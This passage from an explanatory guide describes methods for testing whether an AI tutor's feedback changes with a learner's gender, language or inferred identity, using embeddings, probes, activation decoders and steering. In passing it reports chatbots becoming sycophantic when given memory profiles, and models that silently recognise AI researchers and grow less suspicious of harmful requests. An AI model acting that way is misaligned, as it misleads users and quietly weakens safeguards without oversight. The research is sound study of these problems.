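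They converted each piece of feedback into an embedding, a vector of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the cosine distance between vectors:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v)/(|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction. A permutation test shuffled the group labels 5,000 times to estimate the average distance if gender made no difference.

Changing male words to female ones produced a significant shift in all six models, with small to medium effects, but the reverse change produced no significant shift on this measure. In the explicit condition, GPT-5 mini showed a small effect, GPT-4o mini a medium one and Llama-3-8B a large one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two DeepSeek models showed none.

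Du and colleagues also sent 300 unchanged essays to the models a second time. Three of the six p-values were below 0.05 even though the prompts were identical, which illustrates the problem of multiple testing. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/6, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/6, and so on. It then counts as significant all results up to the last one that passes.

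| Rank | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0112 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.0176 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.0356 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.0530 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.0576 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.6788 | 0.0500 |

None passes, so the repeated runs give no good evidence of a difference. The significant gender results all had p-values below 0.001 and would remain significant after the correction.

The size of the gender effects is harder to interpret. Shuffling often pairs feedback on two different essays, which should normally be farther apart than two pieces of feedback on the same essay. Yet in the repeated runs of GPT-5 mini, the observed distance was 0.1610 and the shuffled distance was 0.1612. The averages therefore don't seem to isolate the change in feedback on a single essay. A repeat of the experiment should measure the distance between two responses to the same unchanged essay and compare it with the distance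 after the swap.

The explicit prompts also vary the name, the pronoun and the type of school together, so any of these could have caused the shift. In the implicit condition, the swapped words often refer to people in the essay, not to its author. Feedback that mentions "Cowgirls" also has a different embedding even if the advice is the same. This effect of wording can't be the whole explanation, because swaps in the other direction should have had a similar effect.

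An embedding distance shows that feedback changed but not how, so Du and colleagues also read examples from GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B. They found more exclamations, personal language and directive advice after female cues, but the counts for GPT-4o mini show only a small gap in directiveness. Expressions that left the choice to the student appeared 28.0 times per 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, the neutral prompt. The rate for Emily was above the neutral rate, though comparing her only with John might suggest that the model gave girls less freedom than usual.

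### Labels in a tutoring conversation

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whole conversations instead of single comments. Five tutors, including GPT-5-mini, helped a simulated student with mathematics, physics and chemistry questions. The tutor's prompt stated the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income, while the student's prompt stayed the same. A judge model recorded, for example, whether the tutor recognized a mistake, withheld the answer and suggested a concrete next step.

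For each question, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the tutor's score under one label from its score under the other. They ranked these differences by size and added up the ranks of the positive ones (W⁺) and of the negative ones (W⁻). The effect size is:

r = (W⁺ − W⁻)/(W⁺ + W⁻)

The score is 1 if every difference favors the first label, −1 if every difference favors the second, and 0 if they balance. Labels for first language and immigration background produced larger gaps than those for gender and income, which fits the strong effect of the English-learner label in *Marked Pedagogies*. The smallest model was the most consistent and the other four all had wide gaps, so more capable tutors were not fairer.

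Zhao and colleagues count a violation whenever the 95 percent interval for r excludes zero. With five tutors, three subjects, six pairs of labels and nine measures, there can be 810 intervals, and about 40 of them would exclude zero by chance if the labels had no effect. A single violation is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than a pattern that recurs across subjects.

Conversations add another difficulty, because the student's second message depends on the tutor's first. If the tutor gives one student an easier hint, later differences between the conversations partly reflect what the student did with the hint. Zhao and colleagues also ran a version in which the gender stated to the tutor could conflict with the gender stated to the simulated student. This separates the tutor's response to the stated gender from changes in how the simulated student behaves.

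### Switching memory on and off

Much like line D, a chatbot's memory adds facts about the user to later conversations. Jain and colleagues point out that developers can't use the memory features of commercial chatbots through the usual programming interface, so experiments mostly imitate these features by adding text to the prompt.

Researchers from MIT and Penn State had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic, or excessively agreeable, if it did not suggest any fault on that person's part. The models received no context, unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length, the student's own conversations, or a short memory profile based on them.

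Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic advice in 30 percent of responses. Unrelated conversations raised that rate by an estimated 9 percentage points, the student's own conversations by 12, and the memory profile by 45. For Claude Sonnet 4, the profile added 33 points and the student's own conversations only 2. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with either kind of conversation but not with the profile. Neither the student's conversations nor the profile had a significant effect on GPT 5.1.

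The unrelated conversations work like an irrelevant label. They contain nothing about the student, so most of the 12-point increase for Gemini may be due to the length of the prompt rather than anything the model learned about the student. The memory profile also came with an instruction to personalize the response, and that instruction may explain part of the 45 points. Comparing prompts with neither, only the profile, only the instruction, and both would separate the effects of the profile and the instruction.

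In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer compared how stored memories and the full conversations they came from affect a model's answers. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked a model a related question with a known answer. The model saw no history, the full conversation, or only the entries that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. The researchers counted how often the model answered correctly without history but switched to the answer the misconception favored when given the conversation or the extracted entries.

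On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7 percent of cases with the full conversation and in 18.1 to 41.2 percent with the memory systems. On science and medical questions, the rate never exceeded 3.7 percent. Bensal and colleagues attribute the increase with memory systems mainly to extraction, which can store the user's claim but leave out the assistant's correction. When the user accepted the correction, the rate on moral questions for the worst system, Mem0, fell from 42.1 to 6.9 percent.

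A tutor's memory can go wrong in the same way. If a learner once wrote that she was bad at spelling and later fixed every mistake, an entry such as "struggles with spelling" records what she said but omits the corrections. Comparing the tutor's responses when it is given the entry, the full earlier conversation, or neither would show whether the summary changed its advice.

Tests with real accounts are more realistic but harder to control. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini paste the same questions into their own accounts, then compared the answers with those from the API. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93 percent of API responses and 35 percent of responses in users' accounts. The accounts differed in history and settings as well as memory, so the gap can't be attributed to memory alone.

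If a product lets users turn memory on and off, the tester can use one account, alternate between the two settings, and start a new conversation for each run. They should save the list of memories before and after every run, because the test can change the list. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that 95 percent of 7,051 ChatGPT memory updates happened without a command from the user.

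### Adaptation or stereotype

A difference of 0.30 doesn't show whether the tutor did something wrong. A teacher may have good reason to explain vocabulary to a student who is learning English, and an author may have added the profile line for this purpose. Feedback that never changes can also be a failure. *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (2026) cites an experiment by Borchers and Shou in which removing important information about learners barely changed the models' tutoring, and treats this as a weakness.

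In the memory experiments, Bensal and colleagues could tell good changes from bad ones because they knew the right answers. They showed that memory can also help, since storing a correct belief fixed 72 to 87 percent of initially wrong answers to moral questions. Writing feedback has no answer key, so someone has to decide what a good comment on the essay would be, and counting comments can't replace that decision.

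Another experiment can narrow the question. The tester corrects the spelling in a copy of the essay and runs both versions with and without line D. These are invented results for two different tutors:

| Tutor and essay | Spelling first with the line | Spelling first without the line |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor 1, original essay | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Tutor 1, corrected essay | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Tutor 2, original essay | 0.65 | 0.35 |
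| Tutor 2, corrected essay | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Tutor 1 comments on spelling only when there are mistakes, and the line about the student makes it give those mistakes priority. Tutor 2 often tells a student with the label to check spelling that is already correct. This is much closer to a stereotype, because the advice is based on the label rather than the student's writing.

Even the first tutor may be treating the learner badly. Her argument has no evidence, and the rubric puts argument first. If the spelling comment replaces the one on evidence, she gets less help with the larger problem than a classmate with the same essay. Teachers who don't know which prompt produced each comment could judge which would help her more. But they may disagree, and some might reasonably want her to fix the spelling first.

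Tan and colleagues write that adapting to a student's attributes may be preferable to "blindness" to them, as long as the teaching approach is explicit and someone is accountable for it. For line D, the author should therefore state what the tutor may do with the designation, such as explain difficult words, and what it must not do, such as leave out comments on the argument. The tester can then define a feature for each rule and measure whether the tutor follows it.

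The school must also check that the line is true. A designation can be out of date, and the experiment would give the same difference of 0.30 if the learner had been fluent in English for years.

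## Reading what the model has inferred about its user

Suppose the school deletes the profile line (D), and the tutor still opens with "Look at your spelling". The model may be reacting to the four misspelled words. It may also have inferred from missing articles and unusual verb forms that the writer is learning English. A tester can look for this inference by asking the model, training a probe on its hidden states, or training another model to describe those states in words.

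Before trying any of these, the tester should read the rest of the prompt. If the learner wrote "we moved here last year" in an earlier turn (E), that turn is a much stronger clue than a missing article. The tester can delete or reword it and see what changes, as with line D.

The tester also has to decide whether to look for who the user really is or for the model's guess. The two can differ, for example when a native speaker types carelessly and the model takes them for a learner. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, point out that the guess has no ground truth outside the model, because the aim is to find what the model believes about the user.

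### Asking the model

To ask the model what it has inferred, the tester removes line D from the prompt and adds a question such as "Is this student more likely (A) an English language learner or (B) a native speaker?" If the interface returns token probabilities, the tester can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" instead of a single answer.

Models can favor an option because of its position. Holmov and colleagues therefore use several wordings, rotate the options so that each one appears under every letter, and average the results. Suppose the model gives "learner" a probability of 0.70 as option A and 0.50 as option B. The average is 0.60, and the 0.20 gap measures the effect of position.

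A guess of 0.60 means little until the tester knows what the model answers when it has nothing to go on. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, measured this with 212 questions that contain no explicit demographic cues, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" They asked 18 models to infer each writer's gender, race, socioeconomic status, location and education, with two possible values for each attribute. They counted declining to answer as the only correct response. The response rate for an attribute is:

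RR = (questions for which the model named a value) / (all questions)

GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 had response rates near 100 percent, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Larger models did not consistently decline more often. Some models guessed only certain attributes. For example, Qwen2.5-72B named an education level for more than 95 percent of the questions but rarely named a gender or race.

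The models usually guessed that the writer was male, White, urban, high status and highly educated. When a model guessed that a writer was female, it often cited care, empathy or planning. In the cruise example, the model guessed a woman because it assumed women plan trips in advance.

These rates probably overstate how often models make such guesses without being asked, because the prompt gave step-by-step instructions for inferring the attributes. When Panda and colleagues encouraged the models to abstain, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, but many guesses of high education remained. Neither result shows what models infer in ordinary use, because a model may infer a gender only when asked for one, or may decline to answer even though its hidden states encode a guess.

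Panda and colleagues also looked for a link between each model's guesses and its normal responses. They compared the normal responses with those the model gave when the user was described as male or as female. For the 157 questions on which GPT-4.1 Mini guessed "male", the normal response had an average embedding distance of 0.93 from the male version and 0.96 from the female version. For the 53 questions on which it guessed "female", the normal response was slightly closer to the female version.

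The differences were small but statistically significant. They don't prove that the guess influenced the normal response, because the topic of a question could affect both. A question about servers, for example, might lead to a technical answer and, separately, to the guess "male".

For the tutor, a useful comparison is a copy of the essay with the missing articles added and the verb forms corrected. If the probability of "learner" falls from 0.60 to 0.15, the model can infer from those errors that the user is a learner. But the question may have prompted the model to make an inference that it did not make while writing feedback.

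A model may also act on an inference about its user that it never mentions. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that models can identify some authors from writing style alone. When they infer that the user is a recognized AI researcher, models including Claude Sonnet 5 can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. According to Holmov and colleagues' summary of this work, the models rarely say they have recognized the user.

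### Training a probe

Researchers can use a probe to look for the attribute without adding a question to the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates a boom in probing to between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to find grammatical categories and other properties of language in hidden states.

Training a probe for English-learner status takes five steps:

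1. Collect essays from students whose designation the school knows, and insert each essay into the tutor's prompt without line D. Learners and native speakers should have written on the same assignments, or the probe may learn to recognize the assignment.
2. Choose a token. The last token of the prompt is a good choice, because by then the model has processed the whole essay and is about to produce the first word of its response.
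3. Save the hidden state of that token at several layers.
4. For each layer, fit a logistic regression that predicts the designation from the hidden state. Choose the layer that does best on a separate validation set.
5. Measure the accuracy of the chosen probe on essays by students who appear in neither the training set nor the validation set.

Logistic regression multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

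p(learner | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

If a hidden state has two numbers, 0.8 and 0.3, the weights w are 2 and −1, and b is −0.5, the sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. The probability is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69. Training adjusts w and b to give the correct labels high probabilities, usually with a penalty on large weights.

Real hidden states are much longer, with 4,096 numbers each in Llama-3.1-8B. With only 1,000 training essays, a linear formula can normally separate the two groups perfectly even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the training essays is therefore no evidence that the hidden states contain information about the labels. Choosing the layer by its accuracy on the test essays would inflate the test accuracy, because one of many layers may do well by luck.

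The tester should compare a probe's accuracy with the share of the largest group. If 10 percent of students are English learners, a probe that always outputs "native speaker" is right 90 percent of the time without using the hidden states.

A probe's reading for a single essay is also hard to interpret when the attribute is rare. Suppose a probe correctly identifies 90 percent of learners and 90 percent of native speakers. If 100 of 1,000 students are learners, the probe labels 90 learners and 90 native speakers as learners, so half of its "learner" labels are wrong.

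Some of those errors may still reflect what the model inferred, because the model could have mistaken the same native speakers for learners. To study the model's guess rather than the user's true label, the tester can train the probe on the model's averaged multiple-choice answers, as Holmov and colleagues do.

### The dashboard study

Chen and colleagues (2024) used probes to show chatbot users what the model had inferred about them. They worked with the open model Llama-2-Chat-13B and trained linear probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The training data were synthetic conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played users with an assigned attribute. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), a reanalysis, counts 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per attribute in the released data.

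Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of probes. For the reading probes, they added text asking the model about the user and used the hidden state after that text. These probes were right for 94 to 98 percent of conversations. The control probes used the hidden state at the end of the user's message and were right for 91 to 96 percent.

A dashboard next to the chat showed the estimates and let users change them. When a user changed one, the software used the control probes to steer the model toward the new value, which changed its responses. Chen and colleagues found that participants appreciated seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased responses and gave them a greater sense of control.

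For the tutor, a control probe is more relevant than a reading probe, even if it's slightly less accurate, because it reads the state from which the model would begin its feedback. The text added for a reading probe may prompt the model to make the inference, as a direct question may.

### What the wording gives away

The conversations may contain clues so obvious that a program could identify the user's attribute by counting words, so an accuracy of 94 percent doesn't prove that the model has inferred it. Garg tested this possibility with simple classifiers that never used the language model.

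The classifiers received counts of single words, pairs of words, and sequences of two to four characters, weighted so that those found in most conversations counted less. Garg calls the accuracy of the best such classifier the floor. The last column of the table gives the floor for classifiers trained on the GPT-3.5 conversations and tested on the Llama-2-Chat ones.

| Attribute | Largest group | Floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | Floor across sources |
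|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

All four reading probes score within the floor's 95 percent interval, and all four control probes score below the floor itself. The floor was about as high when the classifiers used only the user's messages, so the clues are in what the simulated users wrote. It dropped when the classifiers were trained on conversations from one source and tested on those from another, which suggests that they partly relied on the style of the model that wrote the conversations.

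### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The floor is one of two reference points that Garg proposes for every probe. For a numerical target T, let O be the simple information, such as word counts, and I the full input. The floor and the ceiling are:

Floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

Ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T) is the variance of the target, and Var(T | O) is the variance that remains once O is known. The floor is therefore the share of the variance that the best possible predictor could explain from the simple information, and the ceiling is the share it could explain from the full input. Garg calls the difference between them the headroom. A probe's normalized score is the part of the headroom that it recovers:

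U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance. The ceiling for the conversations is unknown, so Garg sets it to 1. The reading probe for gender then gets:

U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02/0.08 = 0.25

Garg reports 0.27, presumably because the calculation used unrounded figures. Both numbers are very uncertain. U would be 0 if the floor were 0.94, the top of its interval, and 0.45 if the floor were 0.89. The test set is a fifth of the data, or 580 to 900 conversations, so the gap of 0.02 amounts to only 12 to 18 of them. Garg therefore relies on comparing the accuracies directly instead of on U.

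U also depends on the choice of ceiling. If even a perfect reader could reach only 0.96 because some conversations contained no clue to gender, U would be 0.02/0.04 = 0.50. A ceiling of 1 can therefore understate how well a probe does, and a ceiling set too low would overstate it.

Garg's results are consistent with Llama-2-Chat having a model of its user. The hidden states are computed from the prompt, so they can't contain more information about the user than the prompt does. To infer gender, the model would have to use the same kinds of clues that a word count can pick up. With a floor of 0.92, probe accuracy could be nearly the same whether the model had inferred the user's gender or had only encoded the words.

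Probes in other studies have passed the same kind of test. Garg reanalyzed probes that researchers had trained to distinguish true from false comparisons of numbers, then tested on statements about Spanish–English translation. The probes' accuracy on the translations was 0.97, while a classifier that used only the wording scored 0.49, about chance. The wording that revealed the answers in the number statements didn't help with the translations, so the probes' high accuracy there is much better evidence that the hidden states contain more than wording than high accuracy on the number statements would be.

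### Data that could settle the question

To find out whether the model infers an attribute, Garg says, researchers need conversations whose wording doesn't give the attribute away. For the tutor, such data should meet several conditions:

- Real students wrote the essays, because a model that plays an English learner may exaggerate the signs.
- The two groups wrote on the same assignments and made similar numbers of spelling mistakes.
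- A classifier based on word and character counts does little better than always choosing the larger group.
- Careful readers, or a strong classifier trained on the full text, can still identify many of the learners.

The last condition keeps enough evidence about the user in the essays for a probe to reach high accuracy. If the tester corrected every mistake and removed every unusual phrase, the essays might contain no such evidence. A probe would then fail even on a model that is very good at this inference. Garg calls this problem weak identification.

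The headroom can also disappear because the target hardly depends on the hidden attribute. If the number of misspelled words almost completely determines whether the tutor comments on spelling, a count of those words would already put the floor near the ceiling, and knowing the learner's designation would add little to the prediction.

Suppose the matched essays give a floor of 0.55 and a ceiling of 0.90, and the probe reaches 0.80. Then U = (0.80 − 0.55)/(0.90 − 0.55), or about 0.71. This probe is less accurate than the gender probe, but it provides stronger evidence that the model has inferred something from the essays.

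Another option is to train the probe on one source and test it on another. Across sources, the floor for gender was only 0.76. A probe that reached 0.90 in the same test would close (0.90 − 0.76)/(1 − 0.76), or 58 percent, of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. The published accuracies come from mixed sources, so they don't show how the probes would do on a source they weren't trained on.

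### Why line D is poor training data

A probe trained on prompts with and without line D may learn to detect the line instead of what the model inferred from the essay. A school might still be tempted to use these prompts because they are easy to make and their labels are certain.

Holmov and colleagues tested the same shortcut. Following the setup in *Reading Between the Prompts*, they put explicit cues about the user in front of ordinary requests, trained probes on the hidden states, and then applied the probes to real conversations. The results are macro-F1 scores, which penalize false positives and missed cases for each value of an attribute and then average over the values. A perfect score is 1.

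| Training data | Test data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit cues | Explicit cues | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Explicit cues | Real conversations | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Real conversations | Real conversations | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Real conversations | Explicit cues | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The probes trained on explicit cues were nearly perfect on similar prompts but did much worse on real conversations. Part of the drop may come from a change in the labels, which were the stated attributes in the test with cues but the model's own multiple-choice answers in the real conversations. But the probes trained on real conversations reached about 0.70 with those same answers as labels, so the conversations contained information that the cue-trained probes missed.

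A probe trained on line D may find nothing in the essay even when the model has inferred the attribute. The training data should therefore contain essays like the learner's, without line D.

### Describing hidden states in words

A probe tests for one attribute at a time, which someone must choose in advance. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced a way to ask open-ended questions about hidden states. It fine-tunes a language model, called the decoder, on hidden states paired with questions and answers. A tester can then insert the tutor's hidden states into the decoder and ask, "What does the model assume about this student?"

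Correct answers to train on are hard to find because nobody can look at a hidden state and write down what it means. *LatentQA* therefore uses generated data with approximate labels. Pan and colleagues report that their decoder can uncover hidden system prompts. This would help a school that could read the model's hidden states but had no access to the author's instructions.

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organization Transluce trained decoders to read a model's assumptions about its user. They report that the decoders did better than asking the model directly, worked in new contexts and predicted how the model would behave after targeted changes to its internal computation.

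Their dataset, SynthSys, contains dialogues in which the model has made an assumption about its user, and covers 80 attributes, such as employment and marital status. To label the dialogues, the researchers ask the model several questions after each one and keep only those where its answers consistently fit the same value. The label therefore describes the model's behavior rather than a real person. Consistent answers are better evidence than a single answer, but the labels still depend on how the model answers when asked.

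### Predictive Concept Decoders

If a decoder reports that the tutor assumed an English learner, the author has no way to see why. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, address this by forcing the information through a short list of concepts. They built the system around Llama-3.1-8B in three steps:

1. An encoder compares each token's hidden state with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps the 16 strongest.
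2. A decoder, which starts as a copy of Llama, receives only these concepts. The researchers train both parts together on web text, where the decoder has to predict the words that come next. The version they chose had trained on 72 million tokens.
3. They freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions from SynthSys.

With a as the hidden state, the encoder computes:

a′ = W₂ × TopK(W₁a + b)

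W₁ measures how strongly each concept is present, TopK sets all but the 16 largest values to zero, and W₂ turns the remaining values back into a vector for the decoder. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

Huang and colleagues trained the decoder on 78 attributes and tested it on the other two, gender and age. With at least 36 million tokens of web text, it was about as accurate as LatentQA, which reads the complete hidden states.

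A tester can inspect the concepts, but they can be hard to interpret. In one example with a female user, the active concepts included words such as "her" and "girl". In an example with a male user, they included the names "Jeff" and "Luis", although neither name was in the prompt.

Both examples also differ from the tutor's case in that the system message contained the attribute, once as "user = woman" and once as a note about "male-pattern genetic predispositions". The decoder read only the hidden states of the user's message, so it correctly found that the information had carried over from the system message. A decoder could do the same with line D and still fail to detect an inference the model made from missing articles.

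### Invented content in the descriptions

A decoder is itself a language model, and it can make things up. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, give the example of a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, held on March 9, 2002 and hosted by Carl Reiner. From the hidden state for this sentence, a decoder might report only that "an award ceremony was held", or it might describe the ceremony fluently but with the wrong host or date.

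Such details can come from the decoder's general knowledge of what sentences about award ceremonies usually contain. Zhao and colleagues also mention too little training data and a poor match between the hidden states and the decoder as possible causes.

They tested several decoders on 1,560 short texts, asking one question about the gist of each text and one about a detail. Each decoder received only the hidden state of the last token, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. For hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, LatentQA scored 0.42 on gist and 0.53 on detail. Activation Oracle, a similar decoder, scored 0.38 and 0.47. Both answered almost every question, so a confident answer didn't indicate whether the hidden state contained the information. A single hidden state may not contain a whole text, so decoders that read the hidden states of every token could do better.

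Zhao and colleagues' alternative uses two models. One reconstructs the original text from the hidden state without seeing the question, and the other answers the question using only the reconstruction. The tester can check the reconstruction for errors. After extra training that rewarded accurate reconstructions, the scores rose to 0.59 and 0.62.

The gain may be smaller than it looks, because the model that scored the final answers also supplied the rewards during training. The extra training made the text more repetitive. In 28 percent of the reconstructions, at least half of the short word sequences were repeats.

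Suppose a decoder correctly recovers from the tutor model's hidden states that the student's essay is missing articles, and then answers that the student is learning English. The decoder may have made that inference itself. The tutor model may have represented the essay's words without inferring anything about the writer.

The tester can check for this by giving the decoder the essay as plain text and asking the same question. If the decoder gives the same answer as it did from the hidden states, the hidden-state reading adds little evidence about the tutor. The tester can learn more from essays where the decoder's guess from the plain text differs from the tutor's own multiple-choice answer. If the hidden-state reading matches the tutor's answer on most of these essays, it probably reflects something the tutor's model inferred.

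### Compressing the user model into one vector

Belief self-distillation, the method of Holmov and colleagues, extracts many of a model's guesses about its user at once. It uses two frozen copies of the model. The "teacher" is given a conversation, while the "student" is given only a multiple-choice question about the user and a short vector, which must contain the information the student needs to answer as the teacher would.

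Training works as follows:

1. Ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user after each conversation, and average its answers over different wordings and option orders. The result is a set of probabilities b for each attribute.
2. Take the teacher's hidden state h at the last token of the conversation, and compress it into a vector of 128 numbers, v = Ah.
3. Add this vector to the student's hidden state while it processes the question: h′ = h_student + Bv.
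4. Compare the student's answer probabilities b̂ with b, and adjust only A and B to bring them closer.

The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(b, b̂) = Σ b log(b / b̂)

If the teacher assigns a probability of 0.60 to "learner" and 0.40 to "native speaker", and the student assigns 0.50 to each, the divergence is 0.60 × ln(1.2) + 0.40 × ln(0.8), or about 0.02. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

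Holmov and colleagues chose 13 attributes. Five are demographic: gender, continent, education, political orientation and income. The other eight describe how the person deals with the AI system:

- trust in AI
- tolerance for its errors
- style of interaction
- benign or adversarial intent
- complexity of reasoning
- interest in the truth
- emotional state
- preferred kind of evidence

The method was trained on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The training data included about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 prompts written to get around safety rules.

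The vector is 32 times smaller than the original hidden state but keeps most of the information about the user. For all three models, probes trained on the vector had macro-F1 scores within 4 percentage points of those trained on the full state. When Holmov and colleagues decoded the average vector, the default user for all three models was a male European with a middle income and no political leaning. Only the prediction that the user had benign intentions had high confidence.

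They also changed the vector to see whether the model's answers would change. In Llama, pushing the vector toward another value of an attribute, such as from male to female, changed 78 percent of the answers about that attribute. Steering the full hidden state changed 21 percent, and a random change of the same size changed 13 percent. Steering the vector also changed more answers than steering the full state in OLMo, by 23 percentage points, and in Qwen, by 13.

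The method was less precise than the 78 percent suggests, because the same changes also altered 37 percent of the answers about the other 12 attributes. A tester who tries to change only the inferred designation might therefore also change the model's guess about education.

These tests use the same kind of multiple-choice questions as the training, so it isn't surprising that the learned vector does better than the full hidden state. Beyond multiple-choice questions, Holmov and colleagues show examples of changed film recommendations and story characters. They also tested refusals of harmful requests, but not educational feedback.

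To use the method on the tutor, a researcher would need to add English-learner status to the list and train on student essays. After training, the software can extract the vector from a new essay without asking the model a question, so no question prompts the inference then. But the vector still reflects the answers the model gave during training, and Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that these may depend on how the model is asked.

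The readings are also sensitive information about the learner. Holmov and colleagues warn against using the vectors to make decisions about individuals, because the model's inferences may be inaccurate or stereotyped. A school that tests its tutor this way should keep the readings out of learners' profiles, where they could affect later feedback.

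## Testing whether an inferred trait changes the response

Suppose a probe shows that the tutor's hidden states contain the learner's status as an English learner, even without the profile line (D). That information may still not affect the spelling comment. To find out, a tester has to change it inside the model while the model writes the feedback and see whether the feedback changes.

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) describes such a test on output language. Earlier work had shown that hidden states reveal the language of a text. Srivastav changed the hidden states of two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, to see whether they would answer in another language. Output language is much easier to measure than a bias in feedback, so the study illustrates the methods and their controls well.

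### Three ways to change a hidden state

The simplest intervention is steering, which adds a vector v to the hidden state h with strength α:

h′ = h + αv

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two common choices for v: the average hidden state for texts with a trait minus the average for texts without it, and the weights of a probe trained to tell the two groups apart. If v is the difference between averages, setting α = 1 moves the average hidden state for native speakers' texts to the average for learners' texts.

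Steering shows whether a direction can produce spelling comments, but it doesn't show that the direction produced this learner's comment. A large α can push the hidden state further than any real essay would.

Projecting the direction out of the learner's own hidden state is a closer test. Let d be v scaled to a length of 1, and let μ be the average hidden state over both groups. The position of h along the direction, and the hidden state after projection, are:

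z = (h − μ) · d

h′ = h − zd

For example, if h = (3, 1), μ = (1, 0) and d = (0.6, 0.8), then z = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and h′ = (3 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (1.8, −0.6). The new hidden state has z = 0, the average. If half of the essays used to compute μ came from learners, this value is halfway between the averages for learners and native speakers, not the value for a native speaker.

To give the model a native speaker's value, the tester can replace the hidden state with one from a matched conversation. The tester adds the missing articles and corrects the verb forms in a copy of the essay, runs the model on the copy, and saves the hidden state h* at the last token of the prompt. The model then processes the original essay with h* in place of h. This carries over every difference between the two essays, so the copy should keep the four misspelled words. To carry over only the position along the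 direction, the tester uses:

h′ = h + (z* − z)d

Here z* is the position of h* along d. Changing only the last token can miss part of the effect, because later layers can still use information from the other tokens of the original essay.

### Controls for each intervention

Any large change to a hidden state can disrupt a model, so the tester needs to compare the chosen vector's effect with that of random vectors of the same length. When Srivastav steered Qwen from English toward Chinese at one layer, 99.4 percent of the characters in its answers were Chinese. With random vectors, 2.7 percent were. In the late layers of the smaller Llama model, random vectors caused some drift into the other language, so passing this control on one model doesn't show that another model would pass it.

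Removing a random direction is too weak a control for projection. In a hidden state with 4,096 numbers, the part along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of the total length. The tester should instead subtract a random vector of the same length as the part that the real projection removed.

A random vector may not correspond to any trait, so the tester should also steer toward an unrelated trait, such as an interest in sports. If doing so produces just as many spelling comments, the effect isn't specific to English learners. The learner direction may also change the model's other guesses about the user, as Holmov and colleagues found with their vectors.

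Testing a single strength is not enough either, because seeing no change may only mean that the strength was too low. Fan and colleagues generated 1.4 million steered responses with three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, and a language model labeled each response as under-steered, successful or over-steered. As the strength increased, the success rate first rose and then fell. Averaged over all strengths, including many that were too low or too high, it was 11 to 23 percent, depending on the model and the type of vector. On two of the models, probe vectors needed about 20 times the strength of difference vectors.

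Over-steered responses can look like successes if the tester only counts a feature. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model steered to use emojis answers a question about machine learning almost entirely in emojis. Srivastav found that steering the last layer of Qwen produced Chinese text that was often repetitive. A tutor that writes "spelling" over and over would count as opening with spelling, so the tester should measure repetition and read a sample of responses at each steering strength.

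The effect of removing a direction also depends on the layer. When Srivastav projected the language direction out of Qwen's early or middle layers, the model's answers to Chinese prompts stayed 89 percent Chinese. Projecting it out of the last layer reduced this to 18 percent, and the model mostly switched to English. The direction was easy to detect even in layers where removing it didn't change the language of the answers.

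### Stereotypes and stated identity

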